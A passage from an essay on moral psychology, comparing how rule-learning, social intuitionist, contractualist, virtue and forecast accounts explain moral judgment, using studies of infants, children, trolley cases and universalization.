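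Nativists also object that Nichols assumes a learner who already has concepts such as intention, cause and wrongness, and who already has both rules in mind as possibilities. His calculation shows how a child could choose between the rules, but it doesn't prove that children learn this way. A choice between a narrow and a broad ban also leaves out self-defence, duress, provocation and many other complications of real morality. Railton's argument about what a child must learn first therefore applies to Nichols as well as to Mikhail.

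### Inferring rules from examples

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the 2016 research, describes the experiments. Volunteers saw examples of people breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, then judged new cases. They counted similar actions as violations, even when the details differed, but did not count a failure to prevent such an outcome.

A single example was enough to produce this pattern. The size principle can't explain that by itself, because one example at the nursery would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The volunteers must already have expected the rule to be about actions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that they had learned to expect this because most of the rules people meet concern actions, though a nativist could say that they were born with the expectation. The philosopher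 Nelson Goodman called this kind of general expectation an overhypothesis. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will expect an eleventh bag to be all blue after drawing one blue marble from it. If Ayars and Nichols are right, people who had mostly met rules about outcomes would expect the next rule to be about outcomes too.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the size principle by varying how many individuals a rule could cover. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the islanders belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from the same group and labelled each as breaking a rule. The adults then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was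 breaking it too.

If the rule covered everyone, the four offenders would be very unlikely to all come from a small minority, and much more likely to all come from a large majority. The table compares the adults with an ideal learner who starts with no preference and treats the four offenders as independent random draws.

| Offenders' group, as a share of the island | Odds favouring a rule for that group only | Ideal learner's probability that the rule covers everyone | Adults' judgments that it covered the other group |
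|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults responded to group size as the size principle predicts, but they applied the rule to the other group far more often than the ideal learner would. Partington and colleagues found the same inclusive bias when they compared people with their own statistical model. They also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight used group size as the adults did, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone, regardless of the evidence.

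The island study shows that people can learn rules that apply only to certain groups through ordinary statistical reasoning, without an inborn tribal bias. Some psychologists think such a bias explains why people learn these rules quickly. This finding supports Railton's view that partiality often comes from the evidence people learn from. But the participants belonged to neither group and had nothing to gain from the rule. People may reason less fairly when a narrow rule would exempt their own group.

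### Rules without forecasts

As far as the participants knew, wearing a ribbon on the island neither helped nor harmed anyone. They learned who was forbidden to wear one entirely from labels, without predicting any good or bad outcome. The forecast account doesn't describe this kind of learning well. May quotes Nichols as saying that only a sadistic parent would use reward and punishment to teach a child a rule instead of stating it.

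A person who has learned a rule this way still needs some motive to follow it. In his 2021 book *Rational Rules*, Nichols argues that a basic way of representing rules brings motivation with it, because people are built to follow rules in general. A defender of the forecast account could reply that people follow pointless rules because they expect trouble if they don't. The best evidence for Nichols would come from people who keep a pointless rule even when doing so leaves them worse off and nobody could find out if they broke it.

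People also seem to respond to rules in cases that arouse little emotion. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, wrote milder versions of Switch and Footbridge, including one about teacups that a child has been told not to break. People's judgments showed the same pattern as in the original cases, which is hard to explain by a learned horror of violence. In another experiment, people distinguished whether an action broke a moral rule from whether it was wrong all things considered. So even if people detect violations by applying rules, they need something more to decide what to do about them, perhaps a forecast of the consequences.

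In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can infer a group's norms without first working out what its members want. Volunteers watched cartoon characters move around a screen and judged how likely it was that the group had a norm of moving in a certain way. They thought a norm unlikely when a quarter of the characters they saw moved that way, were undecided when half did, and were fairly confident when three-quarters did. The researchers concluded that people can infer norms independently of desires. But the movements had no moral significance, so the result mainly concerns how people recognise customs.

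A rule can also begin as a forecast and then lose its connection with the evidence. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told people that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks and asked them to write what they would tell their child if they were a Glerk parent. Other people learned about the berries only from these messages and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. The researchers recruited 360 people for this story and 360 for each of four others about dangers such as tigers in caves.

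Over the generations, people increasingly left out the reason and wrote only an instruction, such as "Don't eat the purple berries". Average agreement that the action was forbidden also rose, on a scale from 1 to 6, from 3.48 among people who read the original stories to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks would be punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

People in the last generation still mostly forecast harm from the action, but many no longer knew why it was unsafe. If someone bred a harmless purple berry, a parent who knew about the poison could drop the ban, while a parent who knew only the rule would have no reason to. The forecast account is strongest here because it explains how people can notice that a rule no longer serves its purpose.

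May suggests that people learn partly by instruction and partly from consequences. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. Children can discover some of these by seeing that nobody gets punished for a white lie and that being told one hardly hurts. This seems more plausible than either theory alone, and it implies that people use forecasts to correct rules that are too simple.

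### Good reasoning from bad teachers

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir mention the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A boy who hears adults condemn many thefts within his own group, but never a theft from a village, should infer by the size principle that the rule protects only his group. Each new example should make him more confident. He has reasoned well from his evidence, but as May objects, that evidence consists mainly of what parents or society treat as violations, which may be a poor guide to ethics.

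If the boy also learns by predicting value, he has another source of evidence. He may take a villager's food, see the man's distress, and feel worse than he expected. If he were only trying to learn the adults' rule, this distress would be irrelevant, because it doesn't change what the adults condemn. The praise he gets at home may still outweigh his sympathy, so he can go wrong this way too, but he has at least some chance of discovering that his teachers are mistaken.

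The mistake is harder to discover when the teachers agree. Nichols thinks people use consensus to judge whether a rule holds everywhere or only in some places. He compares this with learning about the seasons. A child in Australia may think July is a winter month everywhere until people in a film call it a summer month. A child whose whole community accepts an unjust rule hears no one contradict it, and may reasonably conclude that the rule is universal.

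Nichols's theory allows people to adopt broader rules when they get new evidence, but May doubts that this explains the change in attitudes toward gay people. No authority simply told Americans that their old rule was too narrow. On May's account, knowing gay people gave Americans a reason to reconsider the rule, but they also had to notice that it was inconsistent to accept a daughter's same-sex relationship while rejecting others, and then resolve the inconsistency.

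Human judgment data often consist of verdicts without reasons. Like the boy, a machine that inferred rules from them could learn what people condemn without learning whether they are right. Its rules would also depend on which cases people had judged. If they had judged only harmful actions, the machine might conclude that failing to prevent harm is always acceptable. Written principles could state directly which cases a rule is meant to cover, though they would still contain their writers' mistakes.

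Children can discover a rule without adopting it as their own. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, a study from July 2025, children watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighborhood where people behaved either well or badly toward others. The children inferred what else people there would do and adjusted their own behavior to match while in that setting, but their views about how people ought to behave hardly changed. However, a slideshow is a weak influence compared with years at home, and the children may have learned their own standards from earlier teachers in much the same way.

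## Moral competence as social agreement or trained perception

A child who works out a rule from examples, as Nichols describes, uses other people as evidence and then reasons alone. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks other people have a more direct influence, because people often pick up moral judgments from friends and allies without hearing any argument, and use reasoning mainly to influence them in return. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues think people judge an action partly by asking what everyone affected would agree to. An older tradition, going back to Aristotle, compares moral competence to trained perception.

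### Feeling first and reasons afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued against psychologists who thought people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. He means much the same thing by "moral intuition" as Railton does. Reasoning, by contrast, takes effort, and people can follow at least some of its steps. Haidt counts both intuition and reasoning as thinking, so he isn't contrasting emotion with thought.

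He calls his theory the social intuitionist model. It has four main steps:

1. An event triggers an intuition, and the moral judgment comes with it.
2. If the person needs to justify the judgment, they look for reasons that support it.
3. They offer these reasons to other people. When the reasons persuade anyone, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener.
4. The judgment also influences other people without any reasons, because people tend to agree with those they like.

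Haidt thinks that most moral reasoning happens between people. Suppose a woman tells a friend that Robert mistreated her. The friend likes her and immediately thinks badly of Robert, without considering his side. If the friend likes Robert too, he may suggest a kinder interpretation, and the two will trade arguments, each hoping to change how the other sees Robert.

He allows two exceptions. A person may reason their way to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or may imagine someone else's position and suddenly feel differently. He expects both to be rare outside groups such as philosophers. He says a person defending a moral judgment is usually more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth.

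The desire to get along with others can affect judgments before any argument starts. In one experiment Haidt cites, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner, and knew the partner's opinion, shifted toward that opinion before they met. He thinks it would be strange if moral judgment had evolved mainly for accuracy, since an accurate judge would sometimes side with enemies against friends. But much of his evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgment, and he offers his model as a plausible proposal that still needs testing.

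Railton can accept the first two steps, but the fourth is harder for him. If ten friends of Robert's accuser condemn him after hearing only her account, a survey would record ten verdicts that all rest on one piece of evidence. The more people judge in this way, the less we can learn from their agreement about how anyone behaved.

### Did Julie and Mark do any harm?

Haidt's best-known evidence is the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once. In the original interviews, 20 percent of people initially said this was acceptable. After the interviewer answered the others' objections, the figure rose only to 32 percent. Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people keep condemning an act but can't say why. In an unpublished follow-up, he and his colleagues gave some people a distracting mental task during the interview. Those people were dumbfounded more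 often but gave the same verdicts, as Haidt's model predicts if reasoning supplies only the justification.

If Railton is right that people are responding to the grave risk the pair took with their relationship, their intuition is a sound prediction about acts of this kind. People have trouble only when they look for harm that actually happened, because none occurs in the story.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, re-examined the case and found very few people who fitted Haidt's description. Only 14 of their participants were left without a reason to condemn the siblings, and only 3 of those 14 condemned them. This makes it doubtful that people commonly condemn the pair for no reason, but it doesn't show that Railton has found the right reason. Someone who believes incest breaks a moral rule, whatever its consequences, also has a reason to condemn it.

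Other stories are harder for Railton to explain because the act carries no obvious risk, as when a family eats its pet dog after it has died. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about this story and others like it, including one about cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong everywhere. Their verdicts depended more on whether it would bother them to watch than on whether they saw any harm.

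Railton could say that the discomfort is a forecast, perhaps about what else such people might do. But if he treats all discomfort as a forecast of harm, no finding about harmless acts could be evidence against his view. Haidt has a similar problem with beliefs about harm. People who think that life begins at conception usually oppose abortion, and he suggests that the opposition may come first and produce the belief. But the correlation fits equally well if the belief comes first.

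### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Many people feel obliged to vote, although one vote almost never decides a national election, and abstaining is legal and shocks few people. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) explains this by a method of judgment called universalization, in which people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one passes this test because everyone is already free to do so and most people don't want to.

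The method leads to distinctive verdicts on what the researchers call threshold problems, in which an action is harmless when a few people do it but disastrous when many do. In their main example, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook goes on sale. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

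Suppose each person's usual catch is worth 1, so the total is 20. If John alone uses the hook, his catch is worth 2 and the total rises to 21. If all 20 people use it, the total falls to 0. Someone who considers only what will actually happen would let John go ahead. Someone who universalizes needs to know how many people would use the hook if they felt free to. If only John would, the total would be 21 instead of 20, so he may use it. If all 20 would, the total would be 0 instead of 20, so he may not.

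The researchers express this as a formula for the probability that a person finds the action acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is the total benefit if nobody acts, and U(n) is the total if all n people who want to act do so. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between the two totals affects the verdict, and β sets how strict the person is when that difference is small.

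In one experiment, 608 people read about the hook or a similar case, such as gathering mushrooms or trapping rabbits. The researchers varied whether the 19 others had no interest in the new method or wanted it but refrained because they feared the consequences. In a second experiment, with 250 people, everyone at the lake wanted the hook but preferred on principle to fish the traditional way. This time the researchers varied whether widespread use would destroy the fish population.

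| What people read | Found John's action acceptable |
|---|---|
| Nobody else wants to use the new method | 76% |
| The 19 others want to use it but refrain | 44% |
| Everyone wants the hook, and widespread use would destroy the fish population | 51% |
| Everyone wants the hook, and widespread use would do no harm | 93% |

John's own action has the same harmless result every time. Participants knew of no rule against it, and in the second experiment the others refrained for the same reason in both versions, so copying the others' standard can't explain the difference. A further experiment tested whose welfare people had in mind. John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new engine oil that, if everyone used it, would kill the fish and ruin the fishermen but not him. Acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 percent when the fishermen wanted the oil too.

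Not everyone judges this way. When Levine and colleagues gave the same people several versions of the fishing story, 55 percent always approved and 18 percent always disapproved. The remaining 27 percent changed their verdict, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to endanger the lake. The researchers present universalization as one method among several.

The forecast account has a problem with people who do universalize. If John used the hook every summer, he would catch more fish and the lake would be fine. A learner who went by results would become more confident each year that this was acceptable. Universalizing does involve a prediction, but about a situation John knows won't arise, so he never finds out whether the prediction was right.

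Railton might answer, as he could about the trapdoor case, that people are also judging the person. A man who takes advantage of his neighbours' restraint may take advantage of them in other ways, but if he uses the hook when nobody else wants it, they have no reason to suspect this. The experiments don't rule out this explanation. Researchers could test it by asking participants how much they would trust John, then checking whether the number of interested people still affected the verdicts of those who trusted him equally.

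### What people would agree to

Universalizing is a quick way to work out which rules a group would accept. Between two people, imagining a conversation is often easier. Someone who is hungry at work may imagine what an absent colleague would say if asked to share the snacks in her desk. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call this virtual bargaining and argue that people use it to decide when they may break a rule.

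The researchers told 360 people a story in which a rich stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. The damage ranged from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. A separate group of 100 people estimated the least an owner would accept to allow each kind of damage. About 60 percent of the main group rejected every request they saw. The rest approved more often when the stranger offered more, and less often when the estimated amount the owner would accept was higher.

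People who added up gains and losses would show the same pattern. The researchers therefore described the neighbour to 727 other people as either reasonable or unreasonable. When he was described as reasonable, more of them thought that Hank should paint the house and share the money. That fits an imagined agreement better than a calculation of total benefit, though an unreasonable neighbour might also be more upset by the paint.

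In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues turn this idea into a much broader theory. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on agreement. Levine and colleagues argue that, ideally, everyone affected by a decision would bargain over it. Because that would take too long, people imagine the bargain or reuse an old one. If a professor ignores a student's lateness on the first day and punishes it on the second, the student feels that the professor has broken an unstated agreement. People also save effort by settling general terms, such as how much each person's welfare counts or which actions everyone should avoid.

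On this theory, caring about outcomes and following rules are both substitutes for bargaining that take less effort. Cushman, whose habit theory divides moral judgment into model-based and model-free processes, also co-developed this one, which keeps that division. The theory also helps explain why rules have exceptions. A customer who received the wrong coffee can go back to the front of the line, but one in a hurry can't. People can see that the line exists to share the waiting fairly, and the first customer has already waited.

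Agreement does not always produce the greatest total benefit. Suppose two people have ten tokens to divide, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is:

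x × 2(10 − x)

This is largest when x is 5. The first person then gains $5 and the second $10. The total is only $15, but most people would probably consider the split fairer.

The theory appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026 with 27 commentaries, and some of the disagreement concerns its scope. Levine and colleagues accept that it doesn't explain why people condemn consensual incest, or why parents feel obliged to care for infants, who have nothing to bargain with. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* argues that they still understate the problem, because people also make moral judgments about animals and future generations. It adds that rival theories can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow.

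Researchers also disagree about when people make the extra effort. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that people relied less on a general rule as the stakes rose, as the theory predicts. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies that limited mental capacity can't alone determine which method people use, since model-free decisions often persist. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues respond to the commentaries by revising and extending the theory. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, work toward a probabilistic model of the imagined bargain, and Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose the approach for AI systems.

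Virtual bargaining is closer to the forecast account than universalization is, because Hank has to predict how his neighbour would respond. He could be honestly mistaken, or could persuade himself that the neighbour never liked the lawn and would be glad to see it bleached. Either way, the neighbour can correct him after coming home. But Hank is predicting what his neighbour would accept, which may differ from what would be good for the neighbour.

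### Noticing what matters

A person can be good at guessing what others would accept and yet walk past someone in trouble without noticing. Philosophers in the virtue tradition regard this as a central kind of moral failure. John McDowell argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and that no set of rules can capture this sensitivity. Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill, such as playing the piano. Beginners copy a teacher, but they become skilled only when they understand what the teacher is doing and can play pieces the teacher never showed them. She distinguishes skill from routine, such as a familiar drive to work, which people can repeat without thinking.

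In *Attunement and Reason*, the philosopher Wayne Wu argues that much of what philosophers call moral perception is attention. Two hosts may see the same room equally well, though only one attends to the guest standing alone. Wu calls readiness to attend to something "attunement", and argues that people can act on a reason only if they attend to it. Attunement comes from knowing how a subject is organised. A doctor who knows how diseases develop can quickly grasp the gist of a patient's condition, as the experienced nurse did with the premature baby. Wu thinks a practically wise person grasps the moral gist of a situation in the same way.

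Suppose a woman is walking to a concert when a child falls off a bicycle in front of her. The pleasure of the concert is normally a reason to keep walking. McDowell holds that for a virtuous person this reason no longer counts at all. A merely self-controlled person still feels drawn to the concert but stops to help, and a weak-willed person knows that the child needs help but walks on. Wu explains these differences by what each person is ready to attend to.

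Defenders of this view can agree with Railton that people learn to see situations in this way, and that doing it well takes a great deal of experience, but still deny that people learn to predict a quantity called value. If the woman compared values, with helping the child worth 10 and the concert worth 3, she would help, but a concert worth 12 would justify walking on. If her reason to attend the concert is silenced, it has no weight, however good the concert is. A forecaster could copy this result by setting the concert's value to 0 whenever a child is hurt. But the forecaster would first have to recognise this as a situation in which concerts don't count, and in the virtue tradition that recognition *is* the competence. The woman stops because the child is hurt, without also needing to estimate how good it would be to stop.

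Disappointment also has a different role. Suppose the child turns out to be fine, the child's father is rude, and the woman misses half the concert. A learner who tracked only her own reward would be a little less willing to stop next time. McDowell and Annas would say nothing has happened that should change the woman's mind. Railton would mostly agree, because his learner also considers the child and knows that other falls are worse. But he would still expect her to learn something from the outcome, if only how badly children get hurt in falls like this one.

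The forecast account better explains how the training works. Doctors, like the nurse, can learn from test results that they were wrong. If moral attention develops in a similar way, people also need a way to discover their mistakes. They could learn from the reactions of those they help or hurt, but learning from unexpected reactions is the process Railton describes. Teachers could also correct them, but only if the teachers already see clearly.

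### What would count as getting it wrong?

Imagine a farmer who pays a fruit picker a very low wage, in a valley where she can find no other work. She accepts because she would otherwise go hungry. The farmer and all his neighbours think the wage is fair.

Haidt's model describes how the neighbours reach this judgment and doesn't aim to determine whether it is correct. It defines moral judgments by the virtues a culture or subculture expects of its members. The neighbours might misapply their own standards, for example by forgetting that they expect employers to be generous, but the model provides no way to identify a mistake in the standards themselves. Haidt acknowledges that people who follow their moral intuitions on public policy often cause harm, sometimes disastrously, but he needs a standard from outside his model to call those results bad.

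A contractualist would say the farmer is wrong if he expects an agreement that the picker would refuse, but she has agreed. Suppose a day's work together produces 10 to divide, while the farmer could make 6 alone and the picker could make nothing. The product of their gains over these amounts is largest when he takes 8 and she gets 2. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people would call such an arrangement exploitation, and that it would not count as exploitation under the simplest version of their theory. The answer might change if the two had to choose a wage without knowing which of them would be the farmer, as in Rawls's "veil of ignorance". But a theory of how people bargain can't determine which imaginary bargain is the right one.

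A philosopher in the virtue tradition would probably say that the farmer fails to notice that the picker is exhausted and in no position to refuse. This is the most natural description of his mistake, and it would be just as accurate if everyone in the valley made the same one. But it gives him little help in discovering the mistake, because someone who misses a reason usually doesn't realise it, and neighbours who miss it too will tell him he has overlooked nothing.

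On the forecast account, the farmer's sense that the wage is fair includes expectations about how the picker lives. If he visits her and finds her children going hungry, he may be shocked, and he can learn from this even if every neighbour still approves of the wage. A machine that learned only from the valley's verdicts would not have this evidence. But if the farmer already knows exactly how the family lives and thinks they deserve no better, the visit will not surprise him. Because his predictions were all correct, Railton has to rely on his own criteria for a moral point of view, such as impartiality, to say that the farmer is wrong.

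## What experiments on children and on sacrifice cases show

An adult like the farmer has had decades of instruction, praise, blame and experience, so it is hard to tell which produced his judgments. Young children have had much less of all four. If they object to harm before anyone has taught them to, moral competence can't consist only of rules that adults teach or of agreement with friends. It could still be inborn, as Mikhail thinks its basic principles are, or learned very early, as Railton thinks.

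Sacrifice cases such as Switch and Footbridge also test the accounts. Cushman, Mikhail and Railton can all explain why most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Their accounts predict different judgments when the story changes, for instance when the bystander kills the man with a friendly gesture instead of a shove.

### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a play in which a climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. Then either a helper pushed the climber up or a hinderer pushed it back down. After the infants had watched this many times, the researchers offered them the two characters, and infants of both ages tended to reach for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to the hinderer,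 so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

Railton's theory requires children to form opinions of people that don't depend on how those people treat the child. The infants had nothing to gain from the climber's success, so Railton takes the study as evidence that they do this in their first year. He also cites a later experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, in which one puppet helped a puppet that had hindered others and another puppet hindered it. Eight-month-olds preferred the one that hindered it, whereas infants who simply liked seeing help given would have preferred the one that helped.

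Hamlin draws a different conclusion from such findings, proposing in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how experience can shape morality. But six-month-olds have already spent months watching people, so early learning could also explain the results of the hill study.

Other researchers tried to repeat the result, with mixed success. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca and colleagues used one procedure and one analysis, both chosen in advance, in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the results. Of those who saw the climber, 49 percent chose the helper. Other infants saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 56 percent of them chose the one that pushed it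 up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50 percent expected by chance. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in this scenario is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

Defenders of the original finding cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, including the failed replications, and still finds an overall preference for helpers. But pooling can't remove the biases of the original studies, and researchers have always found it easier to publish a preference than the lack of one. The large study deserves more weight for the hill scenario, though infants may still prefer helpers in other scenarios.

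In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 141 eleven-month-olds recordings over Zoom in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. When each puppet always behaved the same way, the infants looked more at the helper. In a second experiment, some puppets behaved one way four times and then did the opposite. In one planned analysis, the infants still looked more at the better-behaved puppet, but other analyses didn't show this. When the opposite act came first instead of last, the infants showed no preference.

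The update rule predicts a different pattern. Suppose a helpful act counts as 1 and a hindering act as −1, and an infant starts from 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. A puppet that helps four times and then hinders once ends with a value estimate of 0.27. If the hindering comes first, the estimate is 0.51, because the good acts are more recent. A puppet that hinders all five times ends at −0.67. An infant who learned this way would prefer the mostly helpful puppet in both experiments, and more strongly when its one bad act came first. If anything, the real infants did the reverse. Infants also usually look longer when something surprises them, but these infants didn't when a puppet changed its behavior, so the experiment found no sign of a prediction error. Woo and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have noticed the change. In an earlier experiment they review, infants aged 15 to 18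 months did reach for the puppet that was helpful more often.

Even an infant who expects a helper to help again may have learned about a friendship rather than the helper's character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) points out that in some experiments the same individual received the help or the hindrance every time. An infant could conclude that the helper and the recipient get on well, and have no expectation about how the helper will treat anyone else. Railton's account requires infants to learn about character, because he thinks their model of people helps them predict how someone will treat a stranger. Some studies do find that infants expect a puppet to treat a newcomer the same way.

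In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping videos, one of a helpful interaction and one of an unhelpful one. The babies looked more at the helpful one. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin notes that babies of this age sleep a great deal and see poorly at a distance, so they have probably never watched anyone help or hinder. Hamlin thinks they are very unlikely to have learned the preference "entirely from experience".

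If other laboratories can repeat this result, it will count against Railton's suggestion that evolution had to supply only a general ability to learn. It threatens the forecast account less, because every learner needs some initial dispositions, and Railton already accepts that infants have curiosity and default trust. An early attraction to friendly interactions would draw a baby's attention to the people it can most usefully learn from. A baby can also look at something without approving of it.

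After the large replication, the hill study no longer gives Railton good evidence that infants judge third parties in their first year. His theory doesn't need the ability to appear that early, and slow development would fit a theory of learning better than a theory of an innate core. But the later the ability appears, the more time adults have had to teach it, so his claim that children learn morality without much instruction depends on what slightly older children do.

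### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

By the age of three or four, most children think that it is wrong to hit a classmate even if the teacher allows it, but that calling the teacher by her first name is wrong only if the school has a rule against it. Psychologists call the ban on hitting a moral rule and the ban on first names a conventional one. Railton relies here on work by Judith Smetana, who found that children of this age treat breaking a moral rule as more serious than breaking a conventional one, and by Elliot Turiel, who found the distinction across many cultures. Preschoolers explain moral rules by the harm or benefit to other people, and think that these rules apply generally. They also distinguish moral rules from matters of taste and from practical rules, such as those about tidiness.

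These are close to Railton's criteria for a moral point of view, and he doubts that children get them from instruction. Few parents reward a child for noticing that some rules don't depend on parents. He adds in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello found that young children also comfort the victim of a wrong who shows no distress. Since these children had no visible distress to react to, they were probably imagining how the victim felt.

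Parents may still teach the distinction without meaning to. A mother who responds to a shove with "Look, you've made her cry" and to a burp with "We don't do that at the table" tells her child a lot about which rules concern harm. The kind of learner Nichols describes could work out the rest from examples, if adults sometimes suspend the rules about clothes but never the rules about hitting. A nativist would expect to find the distinction everywhere. The evidence is strongest against the idea that children accept whatever rules authorities give them and treat all rules alike. The distinction also describes children better than adults, since many of the people Haidt interviewed condemned acts they thought harmless.

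Some children go further and reject what their whole family does. Railton cites a 2009 study by Hussar and Harris of children in meat-eating families who gave up meat from about the age of six. They were more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they avoided meat to reduce animal suffering.

Several rival accounts have trouble explaining why these children don't eat meat. Meat has usually tasted good to them, and family dinners have gone well, so their cached value for eating it should be positive. A child who inferred rules from adults' complaints would conclude that eating meat is allowed, and a child who followed friends and relatives would eat what they eat. On Railton's account, a child who learns where meat comes from can imagine what happens to the animal and respond to that, even without ever having had a bad experience at dinner.

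But most children who learn where meat comes from go on eating it, so the account also has to explain why the same evidence changes one child and not a brother or sister. Some of the vegetarians may have got the idea from a friend or a film. Haidt would add that the reason a child gives an interviewer may not be what started the change. A child who found meat disgusting might learn only later that animal suffering was a good reason to give. Researchers could follow children from before they gave up meat to see whether a new concern for animals came before the new diet.

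### Four more trolley cases

Railton points out that the bystander in Switch and Footbridge could walk away, which is often overlooked in the debate about these cases. Someone who only wanted to avoid distress would do that. Yet most people are willing to kill one person to save five strangers in at least some of these cases, both on paper and in simulations, and they make similar choices when their decision affects real aid to needy children. Railton thinks this is hard to explain unless people give some weight to strangers' lives for their own sake.

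He then tries to find out why they will do it in some cases and not in others. Greene and colleagues had concluded in 2009 that much depends on whether the bystander uses muscular force on the victim, as in Footbridge. Many people who are asked to justify their verdicts instead say that it is wrong to use a person as a means. Four further cases help to separate these explanations:

- In Loop, the sidetrack curves back and rejoins the main track just before the five workers. Diverting the trolley saves them only because a large man is standing on the loop and his body will stop it.
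- In Beckon, a large man stands beside the track and can't see the trolley coming. If the bystander, some distance away, beckons to him, he will step forward, and his body will stop the trolley.
- In Wave, the bystander can wave the five workers off the track. But a sixth worker, standing safely to one side, will see the wave too, step onto the track and die.
- In Bus, terrorists have been bombing crowded buses. The bystander is getting off one, next to a large man, as a bomber runs at the closing doors. Shoving the man into the bomber will kill them both on the sidewalk, and the bystander will fall back safely inside. Otherwise the bomber will get in and kill five passengers, while the bystander and the large man will be safe outside.

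Railton put these cases to students in his introductory ethics classes, who answered anonymously with handheld devices. He also asked whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same after learning that this person had done what the case describes. The table gives his most recent results.

| Case | Muscular force on the victim? | Victim's body blocks the threat? | Would act | Would trust the person less |
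|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | Not reported |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 79% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% |

Muscular force alone can't explain this pattern. The students were as reluctant to beckon as to push, even though beckoning takes no more force than waving and the bystander never touches the man. They also approved of a violent shove in Bus. The simple cached-value explanation also fits these results poorly, because nobody has a long history of seeing people harmed by beckoning.

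The ban on using someone as a means explains the judgments better than force does. It separates Footbridge from Switch, and also Beckon from Wave, where the sixth worker's death does nothing to save the others. But it doesn't explain Loop, where 90 percent of the students would divert the trolley even though the man's body stops it. If an act seems wrong only when it involves both force and using someone as a means, that accounts for Loop but not for Beckon. Neither explanation predicts the approval in Bus, and the combination doesn't either.

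### What the act reveals about the person

Railton thinks the students were responding to what each act suggests about the person who does it. When they imagine pushing the man, they also imagine how it would feel, how it would look to other people, and how they would explain it afterward. Pushing him feels callous, and they find it hard to see themselves doing it. In Switch, standing by while five people die may feel callous instead. Railton can imagine onlookers shouting for someone to throw the switch, but not for someone to push the man.

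On this view, a student's model of people works in both directions. It predicts what a certain kind of person will do, and it also works back from an act to the kind of person who would do it. Suppose that 1 person in 20 is unusually callous. Suppose also that 60 percent of callous people would push the man in Footbridge, but only 10 percent of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who pushed is callous is:

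(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24

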